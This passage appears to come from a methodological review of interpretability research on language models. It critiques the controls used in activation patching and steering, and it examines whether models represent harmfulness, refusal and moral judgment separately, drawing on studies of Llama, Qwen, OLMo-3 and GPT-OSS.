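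Readings along a direction also need to be compared with readings along random directions. In GPT-OSS, the reading along the refusal direction moved steadily as Reblitz-Richardson strengthened an intervention, but readings along about one in five random directions moved as far. The movement was therefore weak evidence that the intervention acted on refusal.

In interchange patching, a random subspace can be too easy to beat as a control. Two activations usually differ very little along a random direction, so patching along it may have no effect just because it barely changes the activation. A fairer control rescales the random change to the same length as the change made by the real patch.

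The test can also mislead when the outcome is already near its limit. Suppose a model has even odds of refusing a request, and two unrelated signals each add 3 to the log-odds. Either signal alone raises the probability of refusal from 50% to 95%, but adding the other raises it only to 99.8%. The first signal seems to block the second, even though their effects on the log-odds are independent. Researchers should therefore choose borderline inputs and, where possible, measure log-odds instead of probabilities or counts of changed answers.

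Reblitz-Richardson met this ceiling in Llama-3.1, which already refused 83 to 100% of the requests, leaving refusal little room to rise. Swapping content between paired requests changed the refusal reading erratically, with a median change of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.31, so the patch appeared broken. But the same patch moved moral judgment consistently, which showed that it was working. Measuring a second outcome that the patch should move can therefore help distinguish a faulty intervention from an unsuitable measurement.

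A ceiling effect can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. In GPT-OSS, an intervention seemed able to increase refusal but not reduce it. All seven requests used to test for a reduction gave the same result, so every bootstrap sample was identical and the confidence interval had zero width. But with no successes in seven trials, the true rate could be as high as about 43%. In a later, graded version of the test, refusal moved in both directions.

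The layer also matters, because an intervention made after the model has computed its answer will have little effect, and the concepts will look independent. Reblitz-Richardson compared how much refusal changed when patches added harmful content and when they removed it. At layer 16, an asymmetry score was 0.82 in Llama and −0.20 in OLMo-3, which suggested that Llama's refusal was much easier to trigger than to reverse. However, patches that removed harmful content had a consistent effect in Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14 and almost none at layer 16, so Llama had probably computed its answer by then. At layer 12, the scores were −0.28 in Llama and −0.54 in OLMo-3, a gap of 0.26 compared with about 1 at layer 16.

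All these examples come from one research programme, and each failure appeared in only one or two models. The list includes only the failures that Reblitz-Richardson noticed. The reasons for the controls are general, but we can't estimate from these examples how often published results fail them.

### Patches that use a dormant pathway

Even a patch that passes these controls might work in a way that the model normally doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

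0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit = x

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the third unit had been copied, even though that unit stays at 1. This happens because the patch uses the difference in the first unit between the two inputs to activate the second. Patching along the first or second unit alone would not change the output.

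Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom handed a book to", where the right answer is Ann. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. Inside one feed-forward network, patching along the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%. After they removed the part of the direction that has no direct effect on the network's output, patching reduced it by only 14%. Replacing the network's entire hidden activation slightly strengthened the preference.

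By contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 141%, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. The reduction was still 128% after removing the part of the direction that does not affect the relevant attention heads. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because every earlier update at a token passes through it, so no signal at that token can bypass the patch. If they are right, the illusion is less of a concern for work on harmfulness and refusal, which mostly uses directions in the residual stream.

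*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". It points out that activations naturally vary in directions that later computation ignores, so even a faithful direction can have a large ignored part. In the tiny network, Wu and colleagues apply the removal test to the third unit, which Makelov and colleagues consider the faithful direction. Removing the ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject this faithful direction.

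The tiny network is poorly suited to this test, however. The same calculation for the misleading direction gives an output of 2.6, so it scores better than the faithful one. If we rescale the remaining parts to length 1, both patches give 5. With a single output, only one direction in the hidden layer can matter, and removing the part that doesn't affect the output turns every candidate into that direction. The network in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so the test can be more informative there. Even then, a large drop after removal suggests that the pathway is unnatural but doesn't prove it.

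Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching inside the feed-forward network changed only 4.2% of the model's answers. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components share the task, so one component can matter even if patching it alone changes few answers. This is plausible, but such a small effect makes the example less worrying for studies that require a patch to change behaviour reliably.

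### How often interventions take the wrong route

Steering with a difference in means can activate unused pathways too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example with two classes, A and B:

| | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Class B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

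The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One unit in the next layer computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄), which is 0 for all four activations. Adding the difference in means to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit's value to 0.5. This increase alone makes the network classify the input as A. Adding it to the second B activation also changes the classification to A, but through a unit that class A normally uses, so a success rate of 100% would not distinguish the two cases.

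In real language models, Grant and colleagues found that patching with mean differences, distributed alignment search and reconstruction with sparse autoencoders all moved activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But an intervention that looks harmless in one context can alter behaviour in another, so they recommend testing several contexts and reporting how far the activations moved.

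Distance from natural activations may not identify the harmful cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they could tell exactly which interventions relied on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, successful patches that used a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

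Training a direction for its effect on behaviour made the problem much worse. When distributed alignment search ran on models with planted pathways, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied on those pathways, except when the pathways were designed to keep every neuron within its normal range. When Liu and Chen excluded the directions that carried the genuine signal, the search often still succeeded, mostly through planted pathways. So if a researcher excludes a known concept direction and finds another that controls the same behaviour, that doesn't show that the model normally uses two separate mechanisms.

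Liu and Chen propose a better check than distance. They limit each later neuron's activation to the range it takes on ordinary inputs with the same answer, then measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including patches with mean differences, depended heavily on activity outside these ranges. Searches that excluded the main directions were less reliable in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of their successes on subject–verb agreement depended heavily on such activity.

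The low rate for standard interventions is encouraging, but the check missed nearly all successes through planted pathways when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. It caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80 to 94% when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. The tasks also concerned grammar, pronouns and names, where a model's answer depends on one or two words. The experiments did not test whether steering harmfulness or refusal is equally safe from this problem.

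## Case: harmfulness and refusal

In ordinary data the labels "harmful" and "refused" nearly coincide, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests will also separate refused from answered ones. To pull the two concepts apart, Zhao and colleagues looked for requests where the labels disagree:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Usual | Exception |
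| Harmless request | Exception | Usual |

For example, Llama 3 refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" This question comes from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain words like "kill" and "strangle". Harmful requests that models answer were harder to find. The models refused almost everything in two standard collections, so Zhao and colleagues added a third that covers more categories of request, including some that models often answer.

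### Clusters at two token positions

Zhao and colleagues studied the chat models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the decision token, because they had evidence that the decision to refuse forms largely while the models process the template tokens in between.

At each position and layer, they averaged the activations of the two usual groups, refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. These averages are the centres of two clusters. They then gave each exceptional request, with activation h, the score

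score = cos(h, refused harmful centre) − cos(h, answered harmless centre)

A positive score means the request falls in the refused harmful cluster. If the activations mainly reflect harmfulness, answered harmful requests should have positive scores and refused harmless requests negative ones. If the activations mainly reflect refusal, the signs should be reversed.

At the last instruction token, the average scores followed harmfulness in all three models. At the decision token, they followed refusal, starting in the early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tested the two tokens before the end of the instruction and every template token, but only the last instruction token showed the harmfulness pattern for both exceptional groups in all three models.

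A single signal that the model is going to refuse can't easily explain this result, because answered harmful requests would then look harmless at both positions. However, Zhao and colleagues selected these requests separately for each position, so the two tests differ in their examples as well as their tokens.

Their monitor, Latent Guard, provides a cleaner test. It averages the same kind of score over all layers at the last instruction token, and they tried it on requests that each model had answered or refused in normal use. Its accuracy also shows how well the pattern holds for individual requests:

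| Share classified as harmful | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that the model answered | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 0% | 21.5% | 8.4% |

The first row is much higher than the second in every model, so the score follows harmfulness. If it reflected refusal, the second row would be higher. But in Llama 3 and Qwen2, the score misses more than 40% of the harmful requests that the model answered. Some of these may be only mildly harmful, since a model is presumably more likely to answer a request when the harm is less clear.

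The score also transfers poorly to other kinds of text. On ToxicChat, a data set of user messages to chat assistants, it flagged only 34% of unsafe messages with Qwen2's activations and 32% with Llama 3's. With Llama 2's it flagged 73%, but also 65% of the safe messages. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to their small and narrow set of training examples, and adding about 50 examples of the relevant kind sharply raised accuracy on another data set. The score may therefore measure resemblance to the harmful requests in these collections more than harmfulness in general.

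### What a cosine of 0.1 measures

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the decision token. On Llama 2, the average cosine between them was about 0.1. They consider this low because activations from held-out refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, while those from answered requests averaged −0.14. But those figures compare activations with a direction, so they don't show what cosine to expect between two unrelated directions. That can range from about 0.02 to several tenths, depending on how the activations are spread.

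A larger problem is that the two directions come from nearly the same requests. For both, the harmful group contained mainly requests the model refused, and the harmless group contained mainly requests it answered. If Zhao and colleagues had computed both directions at the same token, the cosine would have been close to 1 by construction. The cosine of 0.1 therefore mostly reflects how the difference between the two groups changes from one token to another.

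In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were close to orthogonal or nearly parallel, depending on the token position used for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction, taken from the last instruction token, had a cosine of 0.16 with a refusal direction from a later position and 0.977 with one from the same token. Reblitz-Richardson gives little weight to the second value because the contrasts used to compute the two directions overlap.

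Neither number settles the question, because two imagined models that represent harmfulness and refusal differently would give the same numbers. The two-signal model represents harmfulness along a direction a at the instruction token, and refusal along an orthogonal direction b at the decision token. The one-signal model has a single signal for "harmful, so refuse", which it stores along a at the instruction token and along b at the decision token. In both models, subtracting the activations for answered harmless requests from those for refused harmful ones gives a at the instruction token and b at the decision token, so the cosine is 1 within a position and 0 across positions.

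When the two models answer a harmful request, the two-signal model still has the signal along a at the instruction token, while the one-signal model has no signal at either position. The clusters and the Latent Guard results are therefore better evidence for separate representations than the cosine is.

Reblitz-Richardson also measured refusal in GPT-OSS's reasoning trace, the text that the model writes before its answer. The cosine between refusal and harmfulness was 0.49 after standardisation and 0.57 before. The contrasts overlap less in the trace, so these values are more useful than 0.977. But the activations in the trace have a participation ratio of only about 5, so cosines of this size may be little higher than chance would produce.

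### Comparing all four groups at one token

A better measurement would use all four groups of requests at the same token, computing a harmfulness direction only from refused requests and a refusal direction only from harmful ones. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Reblitz-Richardson has reported the cosine between two such directions. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that holds refusal fixed. Some of it found that, in deeper layers, answered harmful requests can still be told apart from answered harmless ones. Another study computed a direction at the decision token from refused harmful and refused harmless requests, and found that steering along it may not cause refusal effectively. We would expect this if that direction represents harm and the model represents refusal separately.

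Comparing exceptional cases can introduce a new confound, though, because refused harmless requests tend to contain alarming words. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) initially reported a cosine of about 0.1 in deep layers between a harm direction and a refusal direction, both computed on XSTest, and concluded that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. It then varied harm and alarming wording independently:

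| Refusal rate | Alarming words | Plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless requests | 59% | 8% |

The model refused harmful requests with or without alarming words, which affected refusal only when the request was harmless. On XSTest, harmfulness and refusal differ mainly when the model refuses harmless requests that contain alarming words, so the refusal direction partly reflected the wording. This made the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions misleadingly low, and the paper withdrew its claim that refusal depends on a separate feature.

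The correction is about what causes refusal, not how the model represents it. A model could refuse almost entirely because requests are harmful and still represent the decision to refuse along a different direction from harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction is also less affected by this problem, because they held out the refused XSTest requests for testing. But a four-group comparison would need harmful and harmless requests with equally alarming words.

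*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) extends the comparison to conversations with several turns. It found weak cosine similarity between harmfulness directions and directions that contrast conversations by outcome. The outcome directions may partly reflect refusal. Directions from the instruction tokens also separated harmful from harmless inputs more consistently than directions from the template tokens. The paper calls the two representations "partially distinct". This agrees with Zhao and colleagues, who used a more direct measure of refusal than conversation outcome.

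### Different directions with the same effect

Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, Zhao and colleagues raised the refusal rate on such requests to 94% with the harmfulness direction and to 100% with the refusal direction, using the best layer for each (layers 9 and 11, respectively). In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused refusal much less often than the refusal direction did.

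The harmfulness and refusal directions can represent different things even if steering along either one increases refusal. Suppose harmfulness is the first coordinate of the activation and refusal is the second, and a later layer adds the first coordinate to the second. Steering by either (1, 0) or (0, 1) then raises the final refusal coordinate by 1, even though the directions are orthogonal. Only steering by (1, 0) changes the harmfulness coordinate.

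On this account, harmfulness is one input to the decision to refuse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that in Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness signal alone may sometimes not be enough to trigger refusal.

### The reply-inversion task

To separate the two directions, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, such as whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could and "No" otherwise. A harmfulness signal should therefore make "Certainly" more likely, while a refusal signal should make "No" more likely, because refusals often begin with that word.

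The results for Qwen2 mostly fit this prediction. On harmless requests, steering towards harmfulness changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left them at "No". On harmful requests, steering away from harmfulness produced "No", but steering away from refusal did not. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in other models.

The result for the refusal direction on harmless requests is weaker than it looks, because the model already answers "No" to these without steering, and a direction with no effect would give the same result. Steering away from refusal is more informative. It tended to change "No" to "Certainly", so the direction does influence the answer, and in the opposite way to the harmfulness direction.

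It is less clear that this influence involves refusing. In this task, "No" answers the question, whereas a model that refused would decline to answer it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction mainly represents surface-level signals, such as a tendency to begin with words that usually open a refusal. The experiment supports that narrower description better than the idea that the direction represents a general concept of declining.

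Zhao and colleagues also applied the two directions to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, so that it would change how the model represents the request and not the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every input token, including the template tokens. When added to the last input token, it can directly influence the first word of the answer. The two directions might therefore have produced different results partly because they were applied to different tokens.

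Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests at several token positions, then applied each direction to the same tokens before the question. In both Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the last instruction token changed the most answers to "Certainly". This supports their claim that harmfulness is clearest at that position, although the other directions may also have worked less well because they were applied away from the tokens they came from.

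The task does not separate harmfulness from wrongness. Zhao and colleagues also asked the models whether a request encourages wrongdoing or conflicts with ethical standards, and steering along the harmfulness direction gave similar results. The direction could represent harm, wrongness or a general sense that something is bad. They also worded the question differently for different models, because the models sometimes responded to the original request instead. This makes the task workable, but choosing the wording for each model could also make a favourable result easier to obtain.

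### The failed random-direction control

Steering along a direction can also change answers just by disrupting the model. Reblitz-Richardson initially found that steering along a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, which seemed to extend the result to newer models, but neither test compared the harmfulness direction with random directions.

Reblitz-Richardson later ran this control on Llama-3.1, using 100 items and 20 random directions at layer 12. All the steering vectors had the same length, first half the length of the model's activation and then its full length:

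| | Half length | Full length |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped by the harmfulness direction | 0% | 0% |
| Answers flipped by random directions (95th percentile) | 61% | 83% |

Before steering, the margin between the two possible answers averaged −1.8, where a negative value means that the model leaned towards judging the request safe. Random directions flipped many answers because they moved the margins towards zero and pushed many past it. The harmfulness direction moved the average margin by −2.1 at half length and −2.6 at full length, which made the model more inclined to call requests safe. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite effect in their models.

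Reblitz-Richardson therefore no longer relies on the 23% result for Llama-3.1. The 33% result for Qwen2.5-14B has not been checked with the same control, so it isn't a reliable replication.

This result shows that a count of flipped answers can mislead without random directions for comparison, and Zhao and colleagues report no such comparison in the original experiment. The failure is also harder to dismiss than one in an unrelated model would be, because Llama-3.1 is closely related to Llama 3, one of the models they tested.

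However, Reblitz-Richardson's failed control used a different setup from the original experiment. The original experiment covered many layers, used a question chosen for each model, and added the difference in means at its original length. Reblitz-Richardson used a single layer and set the length relative to the activation. The harmfulness direction might work at another layer or strength, so the control doesn't show that the original flips were nonspecific.

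When Zhao and colleagues steered towards refusal, most answers to harmless requests stayed "No", even though they applied the refusal direction to more tokens than the harmfulness direction. This is some evidence against simple disruption, because not every large change produced "Certainly". But refusal is only one comparison direction, and it may differ in length from the harmfulness direction.

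Steering flipped the answers to "Certainly" for harmless requests and "No" for harmful ones, but disrupting the model's processing of the requests would also cause errors on both kinds. A better test would steer each kind of request towards the answer the model already gives. Disruption should still flip some of these answers, while a genuine harmfulness signal should make them more likely. Repeating the original experiment with random vectors of equal length would test for disruption more directly.

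### Evidence from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders avoid one weakness of these studies because they find directions without requests labelled as harmful or refused. Researchers still have to decide which learned features represent harm and which represent refusal, and the confound can affect that decision.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sorted features by their causal effects instead of by written descriptions of what they seem to represent. It found distinguishable sets of harm features and refusal features. Changing the harm features affected the refusal features significantly more than changing random features did, and it also affected the probability of refusal. These results support the account in which harmfulness is an input to refusal. Unlike the reply-inversion experiments, this study included a random control.

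The harm features may be narrower than the concept Zhao and colleagues had in mind. They note that such features often correspond to dangerous words in the request, such as "bomb", whereas their own direction is meant to capture the harmfulness of the whole request. A feature for dangerous words would also be active on many of the harmless requests in XSTest. To show that a feature represents harm, researchers would need to check that it is weak on those requests and strong on harmful requests that contain no dangerous words.

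Reblitz-Richardson found a similar causal link in OLMo-3 with interchange patching. Copying only the activation's component along a harmfulness direction from one request to its matched partner produced about 31% of the change in refusal that copying the whole activation produced. The random subspace produced far less in the same experiment. Harmfulness therefore affects refusal in this model, but most of the effect comes from other directions.

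## Case: refusal and moral judgment

A chat model may refuse to help with embezzlement because it represents embezzlement as wrong, or because the request resembles the harmful ones it learned to refuse, regardless of how it would answer a question about the ethics. In the first case, refusal should depend on the same internal information as moral judgment.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, a single-author preprint by Reblitz-Richardson, is the most direct test of this. All its measurements come from one research programme. The author fixed the main decision rules before computing the results and recorded later changes, but no other group has checked the findings. In the companion paper on methods, Reblitz-Richardson leaves outside replication to future work.

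### What counts as moral in this study

The study uses two kinds of moral direction, the first of which represents moral content. For each of three collections of text (short stories about people's actions, fables, and everyday statements about conduct), Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the average activation on morally neutral texts from the average on moral ones. In one example pair, a woman returns extra change that a cashier gave her by mistake, while in the neutral version she only counts her change. Each text's activation is averaged over all its tokens, at layer 16 in OLMo-3.

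The three resulting directions span the three-dimensional moral subspace. They are related but clearly distinct. The direction from fables has a cosine similarity of 0.53 with a direction computed from all the moral texts together, and the direction from everyday statements has a similarity of 0.36.

These contrasts separate morally relevant text from neutral text. Returning the change and stealing it are both morally relevant, so both could have high readings. The subspace is therefore different from an ethicalness direction, which would separate right from wrong.

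The judgment direction is closer to that. It is the difference between activations at the decision token when the model is about to approve of an act and when it is about to disapprove. Reblitz-Richardson compared only items with the same correct answer. Among acts that people consider wrong, for example, the contrast is between those the model condemns and those it excuses. Because the correct verdict is fixed, the direction should mostly reflect the verdict the model is about to give. But one of the two groups must then consist of the model's mistakes, which may share other features, such as unusual wording.

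The refusal direction contrasts refused with accepted requests and comes from the same token, so the cosine between the refusal and judgment directions compares two upcoming decisions. A low cosine would not show that the decisions depend on different moral content, so the study also uses interchange patching.

### When the directions form

In OLMo-3, the moral subspace forms during pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson reports that its cosine similarity with the final pretrained version eventually reaches 0.999, and that chat training then rotates the subspace without forming a new one.

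By contrast, chat training seems to have created a mostly new direction for refusal. The refusal direction's cosine with a precursor in the pretrained model is only 0.155, and estimation noise does not explain the low value. The precursor comes from contrasting harmful with harmless requests. A pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse as an assistant, so this contrast presumably reflects harmfulness and whatever else the harmful requests have in common.

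The two directions also differ in how much activations vary along them. Compared with random directions that match the covariance of the activations, the precursor is at the 37th percentile for variance, while the final refusal direction is in the lowest tenth.

The projection onto the moral subspace fell too. The precursor's projection has a length of 0.33, slightly above the null's 95th percentile of 0.29. The refusal direction's projection has a length of 0.14, below its null of 0.26. The share of squared length inside the subspace fell from about 11% to 2%. We would expect a rise if refusal and morality became more closely linked because they occur together in safety training. But this compares something like harmfulness before chat training with refusal after it, so it doesn't track one concept over time. The moral directions also come from different tokens than the refusal direction,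 which could lower the overlap.

Independent work supports the idea that moral representations form early. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 pretrained and chat models from four families and found that the models already distinguish kinds of moral concern after pretraining, in a way that agrees with human judgments. Reblitz-Richardson also found that, in a much smaller OLMo model, the angles between six moral directions settled early in pretraining, well before probe accuracy stopped rising.

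Yu and colleagues conclude that later training selectively rewires the moral geometry, which is harder to reconcile with a single rotation. A rotation leaves every cosine between directions in the subspace unchanged, whereas selective rewiring would change some more than others. The two studies used different models and contrasts, so both descriptions could be right for the models they cover.

### The angle between refusal and judgment

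Reblitz-Richardson measured the cosine between the refusal and judgment directions in three chat models:

| | OLMo-3 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cosine | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Null (95th percentile) | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Participation ratio at the decision token | 14.7 | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| Approximate share of random pairs with a smaller cosine | 30% | 65% | 20% |

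All three cosines are below the null, so none of the models shows a detectable overlap between the two decisions. Reblitz-Richardson goes further and interprets the directions as closer to orthogonal than random directions usually are, which would suggest that the models actively separate the two decisions.

The last row of the table, which we calculated ourselves, does not support that stronger claim. The earlier approximation from the participation ratio gives a standard deviation of about 0.26 for random cosines at OLMo-3's decision token, so about three in ten random pairs are at least as close to orthogonal as refusal and judgment are. The simulated null distribution for OLMo-3 is somewhat narrower than this approximation, so the true share may be nearer four in ten.

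The combined results from the three models also don't support separation. Fisher's method, which pools the probabilities from separate tests, gives about a one in three chance that random directions would look at least this close to orthogonal. Qwen's cosine is larger than that of most random pairs.

The choice of null could even reverse the conclusion. Under the much narrower null used to compare refusal with its precursor, a cosine of 0.10 would indicate a weak relation rather than separation.

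Showing that training pushes the decisions apart would require either many models whose cosines are consistently smaller than expected by chance, or a cosine that falls during training. These data show only that any overlap is too small for this test to detect.

### Effects of one decision on the other

Two decisions with nearly orthogonal directions can still affect each other in later layers. Reblitz-Richardson suppressed the judgment direction in OLMo-3 and tested the model on 100 harmful requests. The model refused 74, compared with 62 without the intervention, and all 12 changes were from answering to refusing. Suppressing each of five random directions changed no decisions, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect.

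The experiment detected no reverse effect. Interfering with refusal left OLMo-3's accuracy on moral questions within 0.007 of the random controls, although the experiment could only have detected a change of about 0.13 or more. The result resembles the one-way influence in the earlier toy example.

It is unclear why suppressing judgment increased refusals. If moral disapproval caused refusal, we would expect the opposite. Perhaps information associated with approval normally inhibits refusal. Or the 12 requests may have been so close to the boundary that removing any direction near the refusal decision would have changed the outcome. Reblitz-Richardson proposes checking whether the requests were already borderline, but has not yet done so.

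### Patching more of the moral subspace

The main experiment asks how much of the moral content that affects judgment also affects refusal. It extends the earlier interchange patching between matched requests. For each partial patch, Reblitz-Richardson computed

transfer = change from the partial patch / change from the full patch

If the full patch lowers the refusal reading by 0.08 and the partial patch lowers it by 0.02, the transfer is 0.25.

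For this experiment, Reblitz-Richardson needed a moral subspace that could grow. It comes from the differences between matched moral and neutral texts, with its dimensions ordered by how much these differences vary along them. The experiment patched the first 1, 3, 8 and then 16 dimensions. It began with 23 pairs of requests, and a replication added 19 more, for a total of 42:

| Moral dimensions patched | Refusal transfer | Judgment transfer |
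|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Random subspaces, which are an easy control to beat, had a transfer near zero at every size.

Judgment keeps gaining from the added dimensions, while refusal gains nothing after the third. This is evidence that only some of the moral dimensions that affect judgment also affect refusal. It supports a one-sided dependence on shared content, even though the directions of the two decisions have no detectable overlap.

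Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that refusal depends on harm. Patching only the harm direction, following Zhao and colleagues' method, gives a refusal transfer of 0.33, about as much as patching any number of moral dimensions. The refusal results also fit a simple formula in which refusal transfer equals judgment transfer up to a ceiling of 0.25. The fit is weak evidence for the formula, because three of the four refusal values are nearly equal and the ceiling was chosen to match them.

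Harm probably accounts for most of the moral subspace's effect on refusal, but not for most of refusal. In the original 23 pairs, harm alone accounted for 31% of the change in refusal. The three-dimensional moral subspace with harm removed accounted for another 16%, which is near the limit of what the experiment could detect. If the two effects add up, more than half of the change comes from something else. The claim that OLMo-3's refusal depends on harm and not on other moral content therefore applies only to the dimensions tested, and the largest influence on refusal remains unidentified.

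The effects seem to be additive. In the same pairs, the changes from patching the three-dimensional moral subspace and from patching everything outside it summed to 110% of the full change, with a 95% interval of 91 to 135%. It is therefore reasonable to attribute about 76% of the change in refusal to directions outside the 16 moral dimensions.

### How certain is the difference between refusal and judgment?

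At 16 dimensions, judgment transfer exceeds refusal transfer by 0.42, but the study reports no confidence interval for this gap. In the original three-dimensional subspace, the gap is 0.21, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Because the interval includes zero, the data do not establish that refusal and judgment differ in how much they depend on that subspace. Reblitz-Richardson had predicted this inconclusive result from a power calculation and estimates that about 140 pairs would be needed to settle the question.

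The preprint bases its conclusion on the plateau instead. The interval for refusal transfer at 16 dimensions is 0.13 to 0.41, which excludes the judgment value of 0.66. But this comparison ignores the error in the judgment value, which is also an estimate. The methods paper's standard is an interval for the difference, and by that standard the question is still open.

The replication adds less support than the total of 42 pairs implies. The 19 new pairs alone gave refusal transfers of 0.05, 0.22, 0.16 and 0.20. The plateau appeared again, but the evidence from these pairs was too weak to classify. The judgment values were not remeasured on new pairs. All the analyses take them from the same set of requests, so the rise from 0.05 to 0.66 has not yet been replicated.

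Both readings are also projections of internal activations and don't measure the model's behavior. In a related test with increasingly harmful intent, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of requests even at the most severe level, so a change in the refusal reading may have little visible effect on its answers.

### Why the largest moral dimension had almost no effect

The first of the 16 dimensions has the most variance and contains about 97% of the average difference between moral and neutral texts. It is therefore almost the same as the difference in means, which researchers normally use as "the moral direction". Yet patching it transferred only 3% of the change in refusal and 5% of the change in judgment. A researcher who tested only this direction might have concluded that moral content hardly affects moral judgment.

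Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that high variance doesn't imply causal importance. Values along a dimension can differ greatly between moral and neutral texts even if later layers don't use that dimension to compute either decision.

Another possible explanation is that the paired requests differ little along the first dimension. Patching copies only the difference between them, and a request about embezzlement and one about handling money honestly may both be morally loaded. If their values on the first dimension are 5 and 4.8, the patch changes the activation by only 0.2, so it will have little effect even if later layers rely on that dimension. The information that distinguishes the wrongful request from the honest one would then lie in the later dimensions, which separate kinds of moral content. Comparing the size of the change along each dimension would help distinguish the two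 explanations.

The first dimension is also the one most aligned with harm, with a cosine of 0.35. It therefore contains only 0.35² ≈ 12% of the harm direction's squared length, which may be too little to carry harm's effect on refusal.

### Differences between model families

Llama-3.1 gave a different result. Reblitz-Richardson measured it at layer 12, because by layer 16 the model seems to have already settled whether to refuse:

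| | Refusal transfer | Judgment transfer | Refusal transfer from harm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | |
| Llama-3.1, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

In Llama, the moral subspace accounts for most of the change in both refusal and moral judgment. It accounts for considerably more of the change in refusal than harm alone does. This fits the earlier finding that removing refusal lowered Llama's accuracy on moral questions but not OLMo-3's.

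Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the moral dimensions affect Llama's refusal only because they contain several kinds of harm. He built a four-dimensional harm subspace and measured how much of the relevant moral content it captured, giving more weight to the dimensions that drive refusal. The harm subspace captured 21%, while a subspace of the same size built from differences in sentiment captured 24%. So harm is not the whole explanation, but the result does not rule out emotional tone, which overlaps with this moral content as much as harm does.

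The contrast between the two families depends on the layer. In OLMo-3, judgment transfer exceeds refusal transfer by 0.42 at layer 16 but by only 0.10 at layer 12. At the matched layer, the clearer difference is that refusal transfer is about twice as high in Llama as in OLMo-3. Reblitz-Richardson could have chosen any of several layers before Llama's decision, and acknowledges this in the preprint.

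Qwen2.5 falls in between, and the preprint classifies it as unresolved. With 19 pairs, the interval for its refusal transfer is 0.42 to 0.69, so its refusal probably depends on more than the single harm direction. The gap between judgment and refusal is 0.12, with an interval of −0.04 to 0.25, so there may be no difference or a substantial one.

In GPT-OSS's reasoning trace, the refusal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.49 with harm but only 0.13 with the moral content that remains after removing harm. Reblitz-Richardson has not yet run the patching experiment on this model, so the evidence is only correlational and doesn't show what the model's refusal depends on.

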